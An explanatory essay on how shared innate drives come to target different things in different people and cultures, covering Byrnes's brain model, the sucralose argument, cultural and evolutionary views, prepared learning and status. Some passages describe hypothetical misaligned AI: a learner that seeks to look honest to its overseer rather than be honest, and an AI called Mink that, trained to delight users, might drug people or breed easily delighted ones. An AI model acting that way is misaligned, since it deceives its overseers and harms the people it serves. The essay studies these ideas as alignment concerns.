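# How the same innate drive comes to target different things in different people and cultures

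## What a drive is and how it comes to have a target

Most people want others to think well of them, but they seek that good opinion in very different ways. A woman who cares a great deal about being admired, and who grew up in a town where everybody follows cricket, might spend her evenings at batting practice because she wants to be a fine cricketer. Another woman who cares just as much about being admired, but grew up in a devout community, might fast, pray and study scripture because she wants to be pious. In one sense they want the same thing, the regard of people they look up to, but neither would care much about the other's achievements. Aversions vary in much the same way. Nearly everyone recoils from rotten meat, but some people also recoil from pork, and some from a person who has broken a rule of ritual purity.

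An innate drive, such as hunger, is a built-in brain mechanism that makes some situations rewarding or aversive before a person has learned anything about them. A target is a learned concept that a drive leads someone to pursue or avoid, such as being a good cricketer. People seem to share a modest number of drives but differ enormously in their targets. Researchers disagree about how much the drives determine these targets in advance and how much depends on upbringing, culture and luck.

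### Inherited reward and learned concepts

Much of the recent debate assumes a picture of the brain that Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked out at length. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its connections start out more or less random, and its contents come from experience. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes lay down specific circuits that change rather little over a lifetime. The innate drives sit in these circuits and together make up the brain's reward function, the rule that determines how good or bad each situation is for the learner.

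Reward here means a signal inside the brain. Cheese is not itself a reward, though eating it will probably trigger reward signals in a hungry mouse (Byrnes, 2025, *Social drives 1*). By constantly predicting sensory input and correcting its errors, the learning part of the brain builds a world model, which consists of all the concepts and expectations a person has acquired. When a reward signal arrives, the learning part attaches value to whichever concept was active just beforehand, and the person comes to want that thing as an end in itself. If the concept stops predicting reward, the brain unlearns the desire.

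An essay in the magazine Asterisk, by a researcher who has argued since 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised training signals, collects some evidence for this two-part picture. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which is roughly what one would expect if those regions hold the detailed inherited instructions and the cortex is a general-purpose learner. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and send the animal looking for company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which sends signals to its own compartments of the fly's centre for associative learning. These findings fit the picture, but none of them shows that the human cortex begins without any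 concepts, and the researcher, though sympathetic to Byrnes, calls his theory "far from validated in its details".

### The grounding problem

This picture leaves open how a fixed, inherited circuit can respond to concepts that people learn after birth, which is called the grounding problem. Suppose a teammate tells the cricketer that the captain thinks well of her, and she feels a rush of pleasure. The meaning of the words triggered the drive, not the sound of his voice, because he could have said in the same tone that the captain thinks well of somebody else. In the cricketer's brain, the thought "she thinks well of me" is a pattern of activity across neurons, built from her learned concepts of the captain, of herself and of a good opinion. Another person's brain holds the same thought as a different pattern. Genes laid down the drive's circuit before either pattern existed, so they cannot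 include an instruction to connect the circuit to those particular neurons. Byrnes likens the world model to an enormous list of numbered entries without labels, and the circuit still has to respond to the right entries.

Byrnes (2022, revised 2025) points out in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that a learning algorithm needs some signal that indicates when it has got the connection right, and that signal has to come from somewhere. Saying that the brain learns the connection therefore does not help much.

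His solution starts with innate cues, the signals that a drive responds to without learning. Crude detectors in the brainstem can pick out a skittering movement, a human face, a pair of eyes looking at one's own, or the taste of rotten food. When a detector fires, it triggers a reaction, which also serves as a teaching signal. Small learned predictors take the world model as input and use this signal to learn to predict the reaction from whatever concepts are active. Someone who has reacted a few times to a spider in plain view will then react to being told that there is a spider behind her. The genes specify where the predictor's output goes, so the circuit can be the same in everyone even though the world-model patterns that feed into it differ from brain to brain.

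Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on some conspicuous object and afterwards follows it around. In nature the object is almost always the mother, but if she is missing, it may be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a simple visual detector trains a "mother" predictor during those hours and that the training then stops for good, though he offers this as an exercise and says he has not read the literature on imprinting deeply. If he is right, all goslings have the same drive, and each gosling's target is whatever conspicuous object was in front of it during those hours.

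A detector can pick out a boot but not an opinion, so it is much harder to explain how a drive comes to target "she thinks well of me" than to explain imprinting. Byrnes calls the two-part brain and the predictors "rock-solid in my mind" but his proposed circuits for particular social instincts "much more new and speculative".

If a fixed circuit cannot find a learned thought, perhaps some of the relevant concepts are not learned from scratch. Byrnes concedes that one could answer the grounding problem by dropping his claim that they are, although he thinks this would be a mistake. If some concepts were partly innate, evolution could tie a drive to them directly, whereas if the brain learns all its concepts, evolution can shape a drive only through cues and rules.

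### General and particular targets

The two women at the start share a general target but have different particular targets. A general target is described by its role, such as "being admired by people I admire". A particular target is the concrete thing that fills that role for one person or culture, such as being a fine cricketer. Both are based on an innate cue, which for this drive might be a smile or eye contact.

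In a discussion beneath *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of Carol, who deeply admires Doris. Doris likes some particular thing ("honesty, loyalty, baggy jeans, who knows"), and when Carol does it, Doris comes to associate her with it, which feels good to Carol. If Carol admired someone with different tastes, her particular target would change, but her general target would still be prestige, the kind of status that others grant freely out of admiration, as opposed to status won through fear.

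Any description of a drive's general target is a hypothesis and can be wrong. Byrnes used to think that the more people admire someone, the more they want that person to admire them. He now thinks the desire depends on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with the person, so a compliment from a boss can still delight an employee who only mildly likes them. The two versions often agree, since people tend to find encounters with their idols momentous, but in a workplace or a school they would give different answers about whose admiration people want.

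The innate cues for disgust include a bitter taste and the smell of rotten food. The general target, in this case something to avoid, might be "whatever would contaminate me if I touched or swallowed it". For almost everyone this includes spoiled meat, and for some people raised with a rule against eating pork, it includes pork. For others it includes breaches of purity norms, which are rules that treat some acts, foods, people or states as defiling. But a single drive may not cover all of these. People may only be using the word "disgust" to express moral disapproval, in which case the general target covers less than it appears to.

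A person also need not have the general target in mind, since "being admired" may describe only what the circuit responds to. The pious woman might be hurt by the suggestion that she prays to be admired, and she could be right to reject it. On Byrnes's account, she came to value piety because it was on her mind when reward came, and now she wants it for its own sake.

The distinction matters when surroundings change. Suppose the cricketer emigrates to a country where nobody plays. If her target is as fixed as the gosling's boot, she will go on practising alone for the rest of her life. If it depends on continued reward, cricket should slowly lose its appeal, and something her new neighbours admire should take its place. The rule about unlearning favours the second outcome, but an imagined crowd might keep her playing for years, because people can take pride in how they would look to an audience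 that is not there. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes mentions Jesus and cartoon characters as examples of such audiences.

### Three sources of variation

Drives may differ in strength between people. Some people feel pain or hunger more keenly than others, and Byrnes thinks the wish to be admired varies in the same way, down to its apparent absence in some psychopaths. He generally prefers to explain personality differences between adults from the same culture by the strength of their drives rather than by their childhoods. His main reason, to which he adds several caveats, is research on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. The strength of a drive better explains how much someone wants admiration than why she seeks it by playing cricket.

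Experience is the obvious candidate for what sets a drive's target. The cricketer and the pious woman grew up among people who admired different things. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophy paper, argues that from early in human history approval and disapproval worked as reward and punishment, and that norms passed from person to person this way.

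The strength of a drive and the effects of experience are hard to separate in practice, because an inborn difference in reactivity can change what a person learns from experience. Byrnes imagines a woman called Phoebe who barely reacts to a figure at the edge of her vision or a voice across the room, but does react when somebody looks her in the eye or comes up to speak to her. Her social circuit therefore fires mostly when other people are thinking about her. She ends up with a strong wish for admiration and less compassion, even though in his theory one circuit serves both. Byrnes says he has not checked the prediction that follows from her case.

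People can also come to the same target in different ways. Bob, another of Byrnes's invented characters, is a proud wine connoisseur. Someone who met him at fifty could not tell whether his friends revered wine and he wanted their approval, or whether he loved the taste first, came to admire other enthusiasts, and then wanted to be like them.

Chance in learning can lead people to different targets even when their drives and surroundings are alike. The learning part of the brain starts from random connections, and small accidents can grow because praise leads to practice, which leads to more praise. Two sisters with the same coach and the same appetite for applause might develop different interests because one happened to hit her first few balls cleanly. No survey of the sisters' surroundings would have revealed such an accident in advance, even if we count it as part of their experience.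 If chance has a large effect, even a complete theory of drives and cultures will predict individuals poorly.

### Predicting a target and reproducing it

Being able to predict a drive's target is different from being able to reproduce it, though people often confuse the two. Somebody who knows that a town reveres its cricketers can predict that many of its children will want to play, without any theory of the brain, because they can take the children's drives for granted. A designer starting from nothing would have to build a drive, and arrange surroundings for it, so that a new learner arrived at the chosen target. A designer could also reproduce human sorts of targets without being able to predict them. An exact copy of human drives, given an ordinary human upbringing, would presumably acquire such targets, but its maker might not know whether it would take to cricket or to prayer.

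With goslings an experimenter can do both, because the cue is simple and the window is short. Human approval is harder. In his notes on alignment, Byrnes imagines a designer who makes an artificial learner care about the approval of one man, Hugh. The designer can choose Hugh but lacks fine control over how the learner goes about pleasing him. Hugh approves of honesty and also of whatever looks honest to him, and Byrnes expects the appearance to be easier to learn. The learner would then have the right general target, Hugh's approval, but a badly wrong particular one, looking honest to him.

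Some AI researchers follow this subject because the programmers of a brain-like AI, a hypothetical AI that learns as the human brain does, would have to write a reward function in place of innate drives. Human drives sometimes lead to compassion and honesty, so they are an obvious place to look for ideas. Byrnes warns that the same drives might not produce the same behaviour in a machine with no human body or childhood. According to the Asterisk essay, many AI researchers doubt that advanced AI will need a brain-like design. If they are right, the brain is a much less useful source of ideas for AI.

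Scholars of social norms debate a version of this question. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes describes a prevailing theory that people inherit mental machinery specialised for handling rules, and argues that a cultural-evolutionary account fits the evidence better. There are three main views about drives in general. The first is that drives leave their targets almost entirely open, so learning and culture supply nearly all the content. The second is that evolution aims each drive at a narrow set of targets, and cultures vary only within those limits. The third is that a drive is a fixed rule whose content comes from a person's surroundings. Byrnes defends this view for admiration, under the name Approval Reward.

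## The view that drives leave their targets wide open

On the first view, drives give only a rough direction, so someone who knew every drive in detail would still struggle to predict what people will spend their lives pursuing. Some AI safety writers argue for this view from evolution, and some psychologists and philosophers argue for it from culture.

### One purpose, many desires

Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies of themselves, including the copies that relatives carry. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that an animal that wanted only to pass on its genes is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving animals leave no offspring, and it would give up sweets as soon as they reduced its chances of reproducing. Humans, by contrast, enjoy sex with contraception,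 and none of them had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that learning from reward evolved millions of years before the ability to reason far ahead. An animal with no idea of winter cannot eat fat in order to survive the winter, but it can find fat delicious and learn which prey tastes best. Selection therefore favoured brains that found immediate things rewarding if those things tended to go with reproduction in the long run. When hominids began to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already found rewarding. Replacing all of those rewards with a single desire for descendants would have meant rebuilding the brain, and selection works by small changes. Yudkowsky describes the single criterion of reproductive success as having broken up into "a thousand shards of desire".

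### From berries to sucralose

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares develop the argument through food in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the dangers of advanced AI. Natural selection led our ancestors to eat the energy-rich food they needed by giving them taste buds, which steered them towards berries, nuts and roasted elk and away from rocks and sand. Much later, people invented foods their ancestors had never encountered, such as ice cream, Doritos and sucralose, a sweetener that activates the same taste buds as sugar but that the body digests poorly.

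In one thought experiment, aliens watch early hominids from orbit and try to predict what their descendants will like to eat. An alien who knows only that hominids need chemical energy might expect them to love jet fuel. A more careful alien learns that hominid stomachs do best with sugars and fats, and that hominid taste buds feed the brain's reward centres and also favour salt. This alien might predict raw bear fat covered in honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, which has more sugar, fat and salt by weight than ice cream and is closer to what hominids already ate. But supermarkets sell ice cream, and people like it less once it melts, although it is just as nutritious. Sucralose would be even harder to predict, because people who choose it deliberately eat something that gives them almost no energy.

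Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nobody could have predicted the foods people now prefer from knowing what selection favoured, even with a good account of stomachs and taste buds. They also make the stronger claim that the outcome may be unpredictable in principle, because many different sets of taste buds would have steered an ape towards berries and away from dirt. They think that if evolution ran again with slightly different apes, the descendants might have different taste buds and fill their shops with different foods.

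The bolder claim is about which drives evolve, but the modest claim is enough to explain why people who share their drives want different things. The bolder claim also looks doubtful for sweetness. According to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, the two genes behind sweet perception are hundreds of millions of years old and occur in most vertebrates, including fish, lizards and monkeys. A slightly different ape would probably have inherited the same genes.

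The example also overstates how clear it is that people like sweetness because sweet things contain energy. According to *There is way too much serendipity*, an essay on how often random molecules taste sweet, a sugar's sweetness is a poor guide to its energy content, and the best-tasting fruits tend to be the least nutritious. If so, an alien who reasoned from energy would be even further from the right answer. That would support the modest claim but undermine the simple explanation of why the taste evolved.

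In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why people evolved a desire for certain tastes and not for nutrition itself. For people to want nutrition, genes would have had to supply a concept of health, knowledge of which foods are healthy, and a connection from that knowledge to desire. Connecting the taste of sugar to an existing reward system was far easier. This is the grounding problem again, since a sweet taste is an innate cue and nutrition is a concept people have to learn. An instinct can follow its cue very closely. Beavers, for example, plug holes in response to the sound of running water, and they ignored leaks that researchers had made visible but silent.

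The gap between a cue and what it usually indicates does little harm while surroundings stay the same. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that such a gap, though small at first, became big when people acquired new technology. He and Yudkowsky expect something similar with AI. A company might train a system to be helpful and end up with one drawn to cheerful replies from users. If the system later became much more capable, it might invent things it liked even more than cheerful users, just as people invented sucralose.

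### Learned minds and learned emotions

None of this explains the difference between the cricketer and the pious woman, who could both buy the same ice cream. The cultural version of the view starts from such differences. Its defenders belong to the empiricist tradition of Locke and Hume, who held that all concepts come from experience.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues in *Beyond Human Nature* (2012) that researchers overstate biology's role in how people think and feel, and that culture and experience shape emotions and moral values as well as beliefs. On this account, biology provides bodily reactions such as a racing heart or a turning stomach, and upbringing strongly influences what triggers them.

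Heyes extends the argument from norms to thinking in general. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argues that children acquire distinctively human abilities, such as imitating others and understanding other minds, from the people around them. She compares these abilities to reading. Writing is too recent for genes to have adapted to it, yet people who learn to read develop brain areas specialised for reading, so a specialised ability need not be inherited. She thinks infants do inherit a more sociable temperament than other apes have, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and unusually powerful general learning. Such an infant would be very interested in other people but would have no inherited idea of what to admire in them.

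The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett applies the same approach to emotions. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), she argues that infants begin with feelings that are merely pleasant or unpleasant, calm or agitated. Children learn categories such as anger and disgust from the people and language around them, and their brains use these categories to interpret what their bodies are doing. If she is right, "disgust" does not name a drive. An English speaker's reactions to rotten meat and to someone breaking a purity rule would both count as disgust because English speakers have learned to group them. People who learned other categories might have no single aversion that covered both.

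None of the three has to believe that infants start with nothing. Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, defends the opposing view, nativism, but thinks that empiricists can and should accept innate systems for seeing, hearing and registering hunger, along with several partly separate systems for emotion and motivation. The two sides still disagree about whether people learn everything else by a few general methods or by many specialised ones. Carruthers points out that even a desert ant has a specialised method. While it wanders in search of food, it keeps track of its direction and distance from the nest, and then it walks straight home. Simple association can't easily explain this. The ant shows that specialised learning can evolve, but it is weak evidence about how people learn whom to admire.

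Carruthers also warns against treating "innate" as meaning "unalterable". People dislike bitter tastes and food spiced with chilli from the start, yet they can learn to enjoy both. He calls such starting points defaults. An empiricist could accept that a drive is innate in this sense and still hold that experience determines what it ends up targeting.

The evolutionary and cultural versions of this view differ over how much is innate. Yudkowsky's evolved rewards include building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings, forming alliances and arguing persuasively, a longer and more specific list than Heyes or Barrett would probably accept. He needs fairly definite drives because he argues that they keep working in surroundings very unlike those they evolved in.

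The two versions also lead to different predictions. If new options draw people away from the old targets, people everywhere should drift in similar directions once they can all buy the same things. But if culture sets the targets, differences should persist among people who shop at the same supermarket. Yudkowsky and Soares mention chilli as another taste that their aliens would have failed to predict, but it fits the cultural version better. Cooks needed no new technology to use it, and how much people enjoy it depends heavily on what they grew up eating.

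### Wrong in detail and wrong in kind

The alien who predicted honeyed bear fat was right about the general target, rich and sweet food, and wrong only about the particular one. The alien who predicted jet fuel was wrong about both. So the ice cream example is good evidence that particular targets are hard to predict, but it does not show that general targets are hard to predict.

The blogger Signore Galilei tested the careful alien's prediction in *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025). Signore Galilei served rendered bear fat with honey and flaky salt to about ten people at a gathering of bloggers, and six of them rated both the bear fat and ice cream out of ten. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one gave both a ten. Each food averaged 8.5. As Signore Galilei admits, the tasters were volunteers comparing a fancy novelty with their memory of ice cream, so the result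 is weak evidence about anybody else. It does at least cast doubt on the assumption that people would not enjoy the alien's dish. Signore Galilei still sees some merit in the argument, because knowing that people would like a food is not enough to predict that they will mass-produce it.

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, a commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, asked why nobody was betting on the snack's commercial success if a third of tasters really preferred it to ice cream. Others replied that bears are wild animals and very hard to farm. This points to a weakness in the original example, in which Yudkowsky and Soares forecast what taste buds would prefer and then check the forecast against what supermarkets stock. What supermarkets stock depends on cost as well as taste.

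A commenter in the same discussion thought the aliens had given up too easily. The commenter argued that people were always going to mass-produce whatever was easy to mass-produce, which meant cream from domesticated herds and sugar from plants. Large helpings of pure fat also make people feel sick, whereas the fat in cream is dispersed in water and easier to digest. On this reasoning, an alien could have predicted cream and sugar, and only the step to ice cream was difficult. Others replied that ice cream is easy to explain after the fact, and one asked the commenter for a similar prediction about something in the evolved world that the commenter did not already know.

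The commenter offered no such prediction and argued that nobody needs one. A driver in fog does not have to see the whole road, as long as she notices each bend in time. Similarly, someone who eats too many sweets may lose her taste for them by paying attention to how she feels afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that feedback helps only with problems that show up early enough. Nobody could have observed a taste for sucralose before sucralose existed, and an AI's strange preferences might stay hidden until it was powerful enough to act on them. I find their answer stronger for AI than for people, who can keep changing their tastes all their lives.

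The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, suggests asking separately how well evolution broke reproduction down into simpler goals and how well it got people to pursue those goals, though dynomight doubts whether it makes sense to talk about evolution's aims at all. People's liking for sucralose is a failure only in how reproduction was broken down. Someone who knew only that selection favoured energy-rich diets would not predict it, but someone who knew that the drive responds to sweet receptors on the tongue could predict that people would like anything that activated them, with or without calories, even without foreseeing the particular chemical. Some writers make a similar case for status, and think evolution aimed people at it rather well.

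Chilli is a harder case for anyone who thinks that general targets are foreseeable. Since pain is aversive, we would expect people to avoid foods that hurt, yet many people season their food with chilli. An alien might have predicted this better if it had known that people can come to like what those around them enjoy, but it would have been relying on facts about learning and culture as well as pain. If Barrett is right, the same difficulty affects disgust. An observer could not work out the targets of disgust from the innate part alone, because the category itself comes from culture. Someone who knew the culture well might still predict its aversions quite accurately.

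Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason to doubt that correctly predicting the kind of thing an AI will want would be much comfort. They imagine an AI called Mink that is trained to delight its users and ends up wanting exactly that. Mink would then prefer people who are easy to delight, so it might keep people on drugs or breed people who are. They compare this with meat, which people still eat as their ancestors did, though much of it now comes from factory farms. They do not present Mink as a prediction, and the story assumes that the AI has the power to rearrange the world to suit itself. Under that assumption, someone could correctly predict that Mink would want delighted users and still miss what mattered most to those users.

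## The view that evolution aims drives at a narrow set of targets

The careful alien in Yudkowsky and Soares's story knew that hominids need energy and that their taste buds favour sugar, fat and salt. Many evolutionary psychologists would say the alien needed to know more. They think natural selection gave people some broad likes and dislikes, and also expectations about what is poisonous, dangerous or worth wanting. Someone who knew those expectations could predict much of what people pursue and avoid. Cultures would still differ, but within limits, and some of the differences would be predictable from local conditions.

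### Evoked and transmitted culture

In 1992, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed an explanation for how cultures could differ even if all people inherit the same mental machinery. They imagined identical jukeboxes all over the world, each with a large stock of records and a program that picks one according to local conditions. Every jukebox in Brazil would play one tune and every jukebox in England another. A visitor might take these for two musical traditions, although no jukebox had copied its neighbours. *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, by Boyd and Richerson, summarises this explanation before criticising it.

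Tooby and Cosmides used the term evoked culture for differences that arise when one mechanism responds differently to different surroundings. They suggested, for example, that ecological conditions might evoke different attitudes to sharing in different groups of hunter-gatherers. Transmitted culture, by contrast, consists of the ideas and values that people pick up from those around them, such as a language or a recipe.

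It can be hard to tell whether a cultural difference is evoked by local conditions or transmitted from person to person until somebody moves. If an emigrant's attitude to sharing depended only on the local food supply, it should change soon after she moved somewhere with a different supply, even if she never spoke to her new neighbours. But an emigrating cricketer cannot start wanting whatever her new neighbours admire until she finds out what that is. Cricket is plainly transmitted, since nobody is born knowing it. How fiercely people in a town compete for admiration might still be partly evoked, for instance by how much people there gain from a good reputation.

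Nettle (2009) argues in *Beyond nature versus culture* that the two explanations are compatible. He points out that culture can influence people only because evolution gave them mechanisms that make this possible. So an explanation of the cricketer's ambition that mentions only her town is incomplete, because it does not explain why a child there would come to care what the town admires.

Evolutionary psychologists also think that inherited expectations supply much of what people appear to learn from their culture. Boyd and Richerson give an example from the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who worked among the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon. According to Boyer, once a Fang child has learned that ghosts are beings with minds, she doesn't have to be taught that ghosts can see things or want things, because she already expects this of anything with a mind. A Californian child who hears about angels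 fills in much the same details. If drives worked like this, the cricketer would have had to learn that her town admired cricketers, but not that the regard of admired people is worth having.

Boyd and Richerson accept that all learning needs some inherited structure, but they deny that anyone could work out the content of a culture from it, mainly because complex customs and tools build up through many small steps. The mariner's compass began with Chinese geomancers, who laid polished magnetite spoons on smooth surfaces for divination. Sailors later floated magnetised needles on water, then mounted the needle on a pin, and European seamen added a card with 32 points. None of these people had the finished compass in mind. Boyd and Richerson add that people benefit from what earlier generations worked out only if they are fairly credulous about local custom, which means they will also take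 up harmful beliefs.

This objection is strong against anyone who hopes to predict particular targets. Someone with a complete knowledge of Stone Age psychology could not have predicted cricket or any particular body of scripture, but might have predicted that people who play a game together will admire whoever plays it best.

### What a mechanism evolved for and what triggers it

Even a mechanism with a narrow purpose can respond to a wide range of things. *Modularity and relevance* (Sperber, 2005) distinguishes between the actual domain of a mental mechanism, which is everything that meets its input conditions, and its proper domain, which is the category of things those conditions serve, imperfectly, to pick out. The proper domain of a snake detector is snakes, but its actual domain includes a piece of wood that looks like a snake and excludes a snake that looks like a piece of wood.

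Sperber and Hirschfeld, in *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity*, point out that others can exploit the gap between what a mechanism evolved to detect and what triggers it. Many insect-eating birds avoid wasps. Hover flies, which are good to eat, have evolved black and yellow stripes that trigger the birds' wasp detectors. Humans exploit one another's detectors far more than other animals do, because triggering them is a reliable way to get attention. For example, people make portraits, caricatures and masks, which trigger the mechanism for recognising faces. Caricatures often exaggerate the features that the mechanism responds to, so they may trigger it more strongly than a real face would.

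Sucralose fits this description. The proper domain of the sweet receptors is presumably sugary food, and sucralose falls in their actual domain. Yudkowsky and Soares treat such cases as evidence that targets are unpredictable, whereas Sperber and Hirschfeld's examples suggest that inventions cluster around the mechanism they exploit. Someone who knew about the face detector could have predicted that people would make many things that look like faces, though not any particular carnival mask. The comparison is limited because Sperber and Hirschfeld mostly discuss mechanisms for recognising and classifying things, and a drive might have looser input conditions than a face detector. They also assume, without arguing for it, that the mind consists largely of such specialised mechanisms.

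Sperber and Hirschfeld also try to explain why some customs last. A story passed along a chain of people soon becomes distorted, and imitation copies only visible behaviour, not the beliefs behind it. Yet many rituals and beliefs survive for generations. Sperber and Hirschfeld argue that children reconstruct what they see and hear with the help of inherited dispositions, rather than simply copying it, so versions that suit those dispositions keep reappearing. If the same is true of drives, a culture could attach a drive to an odd target for a while, but the target should drift back towards something that triggers the drive more easily. Sperber and Hirschfeld consider their explanation compatible with a rival one, that people prefer to copy whoever is prestigious or whatever is common. That kind of copying could keep an odd target going indefinitely.

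People may also differ more in what they profess than in how they think. The Vezo of Madagascar say publicly that a person's ethnic identity depends on how she lives, not on her birth. But when the anthropologist Rita Astuti told Vezo adults about a baby raised by another group, they reasoned as if birth determined the baby's identity. Vezo children followed the public view when the adoptive parents came from a closely related group, but reasoned as if birth determined identity when the group was more distant. These are beliefs, not desires, but they are a reason to be cautious about using what people say they value to measure how much human targets vary.

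### Prepared learning

The best evidence that evolution narrows what animals come to want or avoid is from experiments on prepared learning, an inherited readiness to learn some associations faster than others. The classic experiment grew out of research on how low doses of radiation affect rats. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, recounts that John Garcia and his colleagues found hardly any effects, except that the rats drank less in the radiation chamber, though not in their home cages. The water bottles were plastic in the chamber and glass in the home cages, and Garcia suspected that the rats were reacting to a slight taste in the water.

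In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966), rats tasted saccharin and set off a light and a noise whenever they licked a drinking spout. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite. Neither the taste being easier to learn about nor illness being a stronger punishment than shock would alone explain this result. In the first case, both groups should have avoided the taste more, and in the second, the ill rats should have avoided everything more than the shocked rats did.

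But the experiment had no control groups, and critics pointed out that the rats might not have learned any association. Perhaps a shock makes a rat wary of lights and noises in general, and illness makes it wary of unfamiliar tastes. Domjan and Van Miller found in 1981 that shock and illness do have these effects, but only briefly. They then gave each rat a single learning session in which a lick produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by lithium, a shock or a harmless salt injection. The next day they gave lithium to the shocked rats and shocks to the rats that had received lithium, so that both groups had experienced both. On the sixth day the rats could drink plain water from one spout or lick another that produced their original cue. The rats almost completely avoided the taste that had come before illness and the light that had come before shock, but showed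 no sign of having learned to avoid the taste that came before shock or the light that came before illness.

This result is hard to explain without an inherited bias, though Domjan notes that almost all the thorough controls come from his own laboratory. He also notes that other researchers, under very different conditions, have taught rats to avoid a taste by pairing it with shock. So the bias makes some targets much easier to acquire without making the others impossible.

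People seem to learn about food in a similar way. Carruthers gives the example of someone who eats a chicken salad and wakes in the night vomiting. Afterwards the thought of eating chicken may repel her, though she still likes salad. One bout of illness is enough, and Carruthers suggests that nausea triggers a search of memory for the most likely cause among the foods she has recently eaten. Such a mechanism would restrict the target to something she ate, but people eat different things, so two people with identical disgust systems could develop lifelong aversions to different foods.

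Animals can also learn fears by watching others, and here too some objects seem easier to learn to fear. *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) used videotapes of monkeys behaving fearfully, spliced so that the monkeys appeared to be reacting to toy snakes, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. Different groups of monkeys each watched one kind of tape for 12 sessions. The monkeys that saw fear of the snakes or the crocodile became afraid of these objects, but the monkeys that saw the same fear directed at flowers or the rabbit did not become afraid of those. The fear was transmitted, in Tooby and Cosmides's sense, but only for some of the objects.

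In a follow-up the next year, Cook and Mineka checked whether the flowers were just harder to notice or remember. Monkeys had to tell pictures apart to get food, and they learned about as quickly with the flowers as with the snakes.

The evidence that people have a similar readiness to fear snakes is weaker. In a typical experiment, volunteers get mild electric shocks while looking at pictures of snakes or spiders, and of something harmless such as flowers, and the experimenters measure how much their skin sweats. The psychologist Richard McNally reviewed this research in 1987 and found consistent support for only one prediction, that reactions to snakes and spiders fade more slowly once the shocks stop. He found little good evidence that people learn those reactions faster. In 2018 a systematic review by Fredrik Åhs and colleagues found that even the slower fading was inconsistent from study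 to study.

The psychologist Graham Davey suggested in 1995 that volunteers may simply arrive at the laboratory expecting snakes to go with something unpleasant. That expectation would not require a special inherited link between snakes and fear, since adults have heard about dangerous snakes all their lives. Sperber and Hirschfeld's example of wolves shows how strong such lessons can be. Children in modern societies learn very early that wolves hunt people, which Sperber and Hirschfeld say is untrue, and few ever meet one outside a zoo. An experiment on adults cannot easily separate what they inherited from what they learned from stories.

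### Status as a target

It would be more surprising if evolution could aim a drive at something abstract, such as status, than at flavours or snakes, which an animal can taste or see. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a post by Eli Tyre, who writes about AI safety, responds to people who cite contraception as proof that natural selection failed to make humans want what it selected for. Tyre agrees that it failed to make them want reproductive success, but argues that it did remarkably well at making them want status.

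The signs of high status vary enormously. Tyre mentions money, technical skill, military success and the citation scores of academics. Yet people reliably learn what counts as high status around them, and many plan for decades to get it, in careers their distant ancestors could not have imagined. On this account, the drive has kept its general target despite great changes in surroundings, which would be surprising if evolution had left us with a thousand separate desires.

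Tyre contrasts this with heterosexual men's attraction to women. These men tend to like certain visible features that once correlated with fertility and health, and a man who learns that a woman is infertile does not usually find her less attractive. Here evolution seems to have instilled a liking for the visible signs rather than for fertility itself. Tyre says he could not list similar visible features for status. People work hard for a good reputation on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face, so they cannot just be seeking smiles and admiring looks.

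Tyre later called the post badly written and narrowed its claim. One explanation of why people do not want reproductive success for its own sake is that evolution can instil only desires for things close to the senses, and he thinks status is a counterexample to that explanation. He does not think that evolution succeeded overall, or that it will be easy to give an AI the goals its makers intend. He guesses that people ended up with status as a goal instead of reproductive success because a concept of status was more useful to our ancestors or easier to build into a brain.

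All of this rests on everyday observation, and Tyre does not try to show that people in every culture seek status in the same sense. If he is right, though, an alien that knew about the drive could predict that people in a newly discovered town would compete for one another's regard, but not whether they would do so by playing cricket or by praying. The drive would have a narrow general target but leave the particular one almost entirely open.

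### Whether the target came before the arrow

Tyre raised one of the main objections himself, in a footnote. If an archer shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the arrow, she will always seem to have hit the bullseye. Perhaps people call something "status" because humans turned out to want it, in which case humans wanting status is not an achievement of evolution.

A commenter who otherwise thinks Tyre's point is true and valuable objects that if people had slightly different genes and pursued slightly different things, we would call those things status. Grooming marks status in some primates, but learning this did not make the commenter want more grooming. So people pursue the human kind of status, which we identified by watching humans, rather than status in general as a biologist might define it for all animals.

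The idea can also seem to explain too much. Another commenter imagined a man deciding whether to see his friends or work on a project. We can say that he is improving his standing among his friends if he sees them, and that he is after a promotion if he works. Someone replied that the idea still rules out a lot, because most things he could do with his evening would either not affect his standing or harm it. This reply seems right, but only if we can tell what would harm his standing without looking at what he wants.

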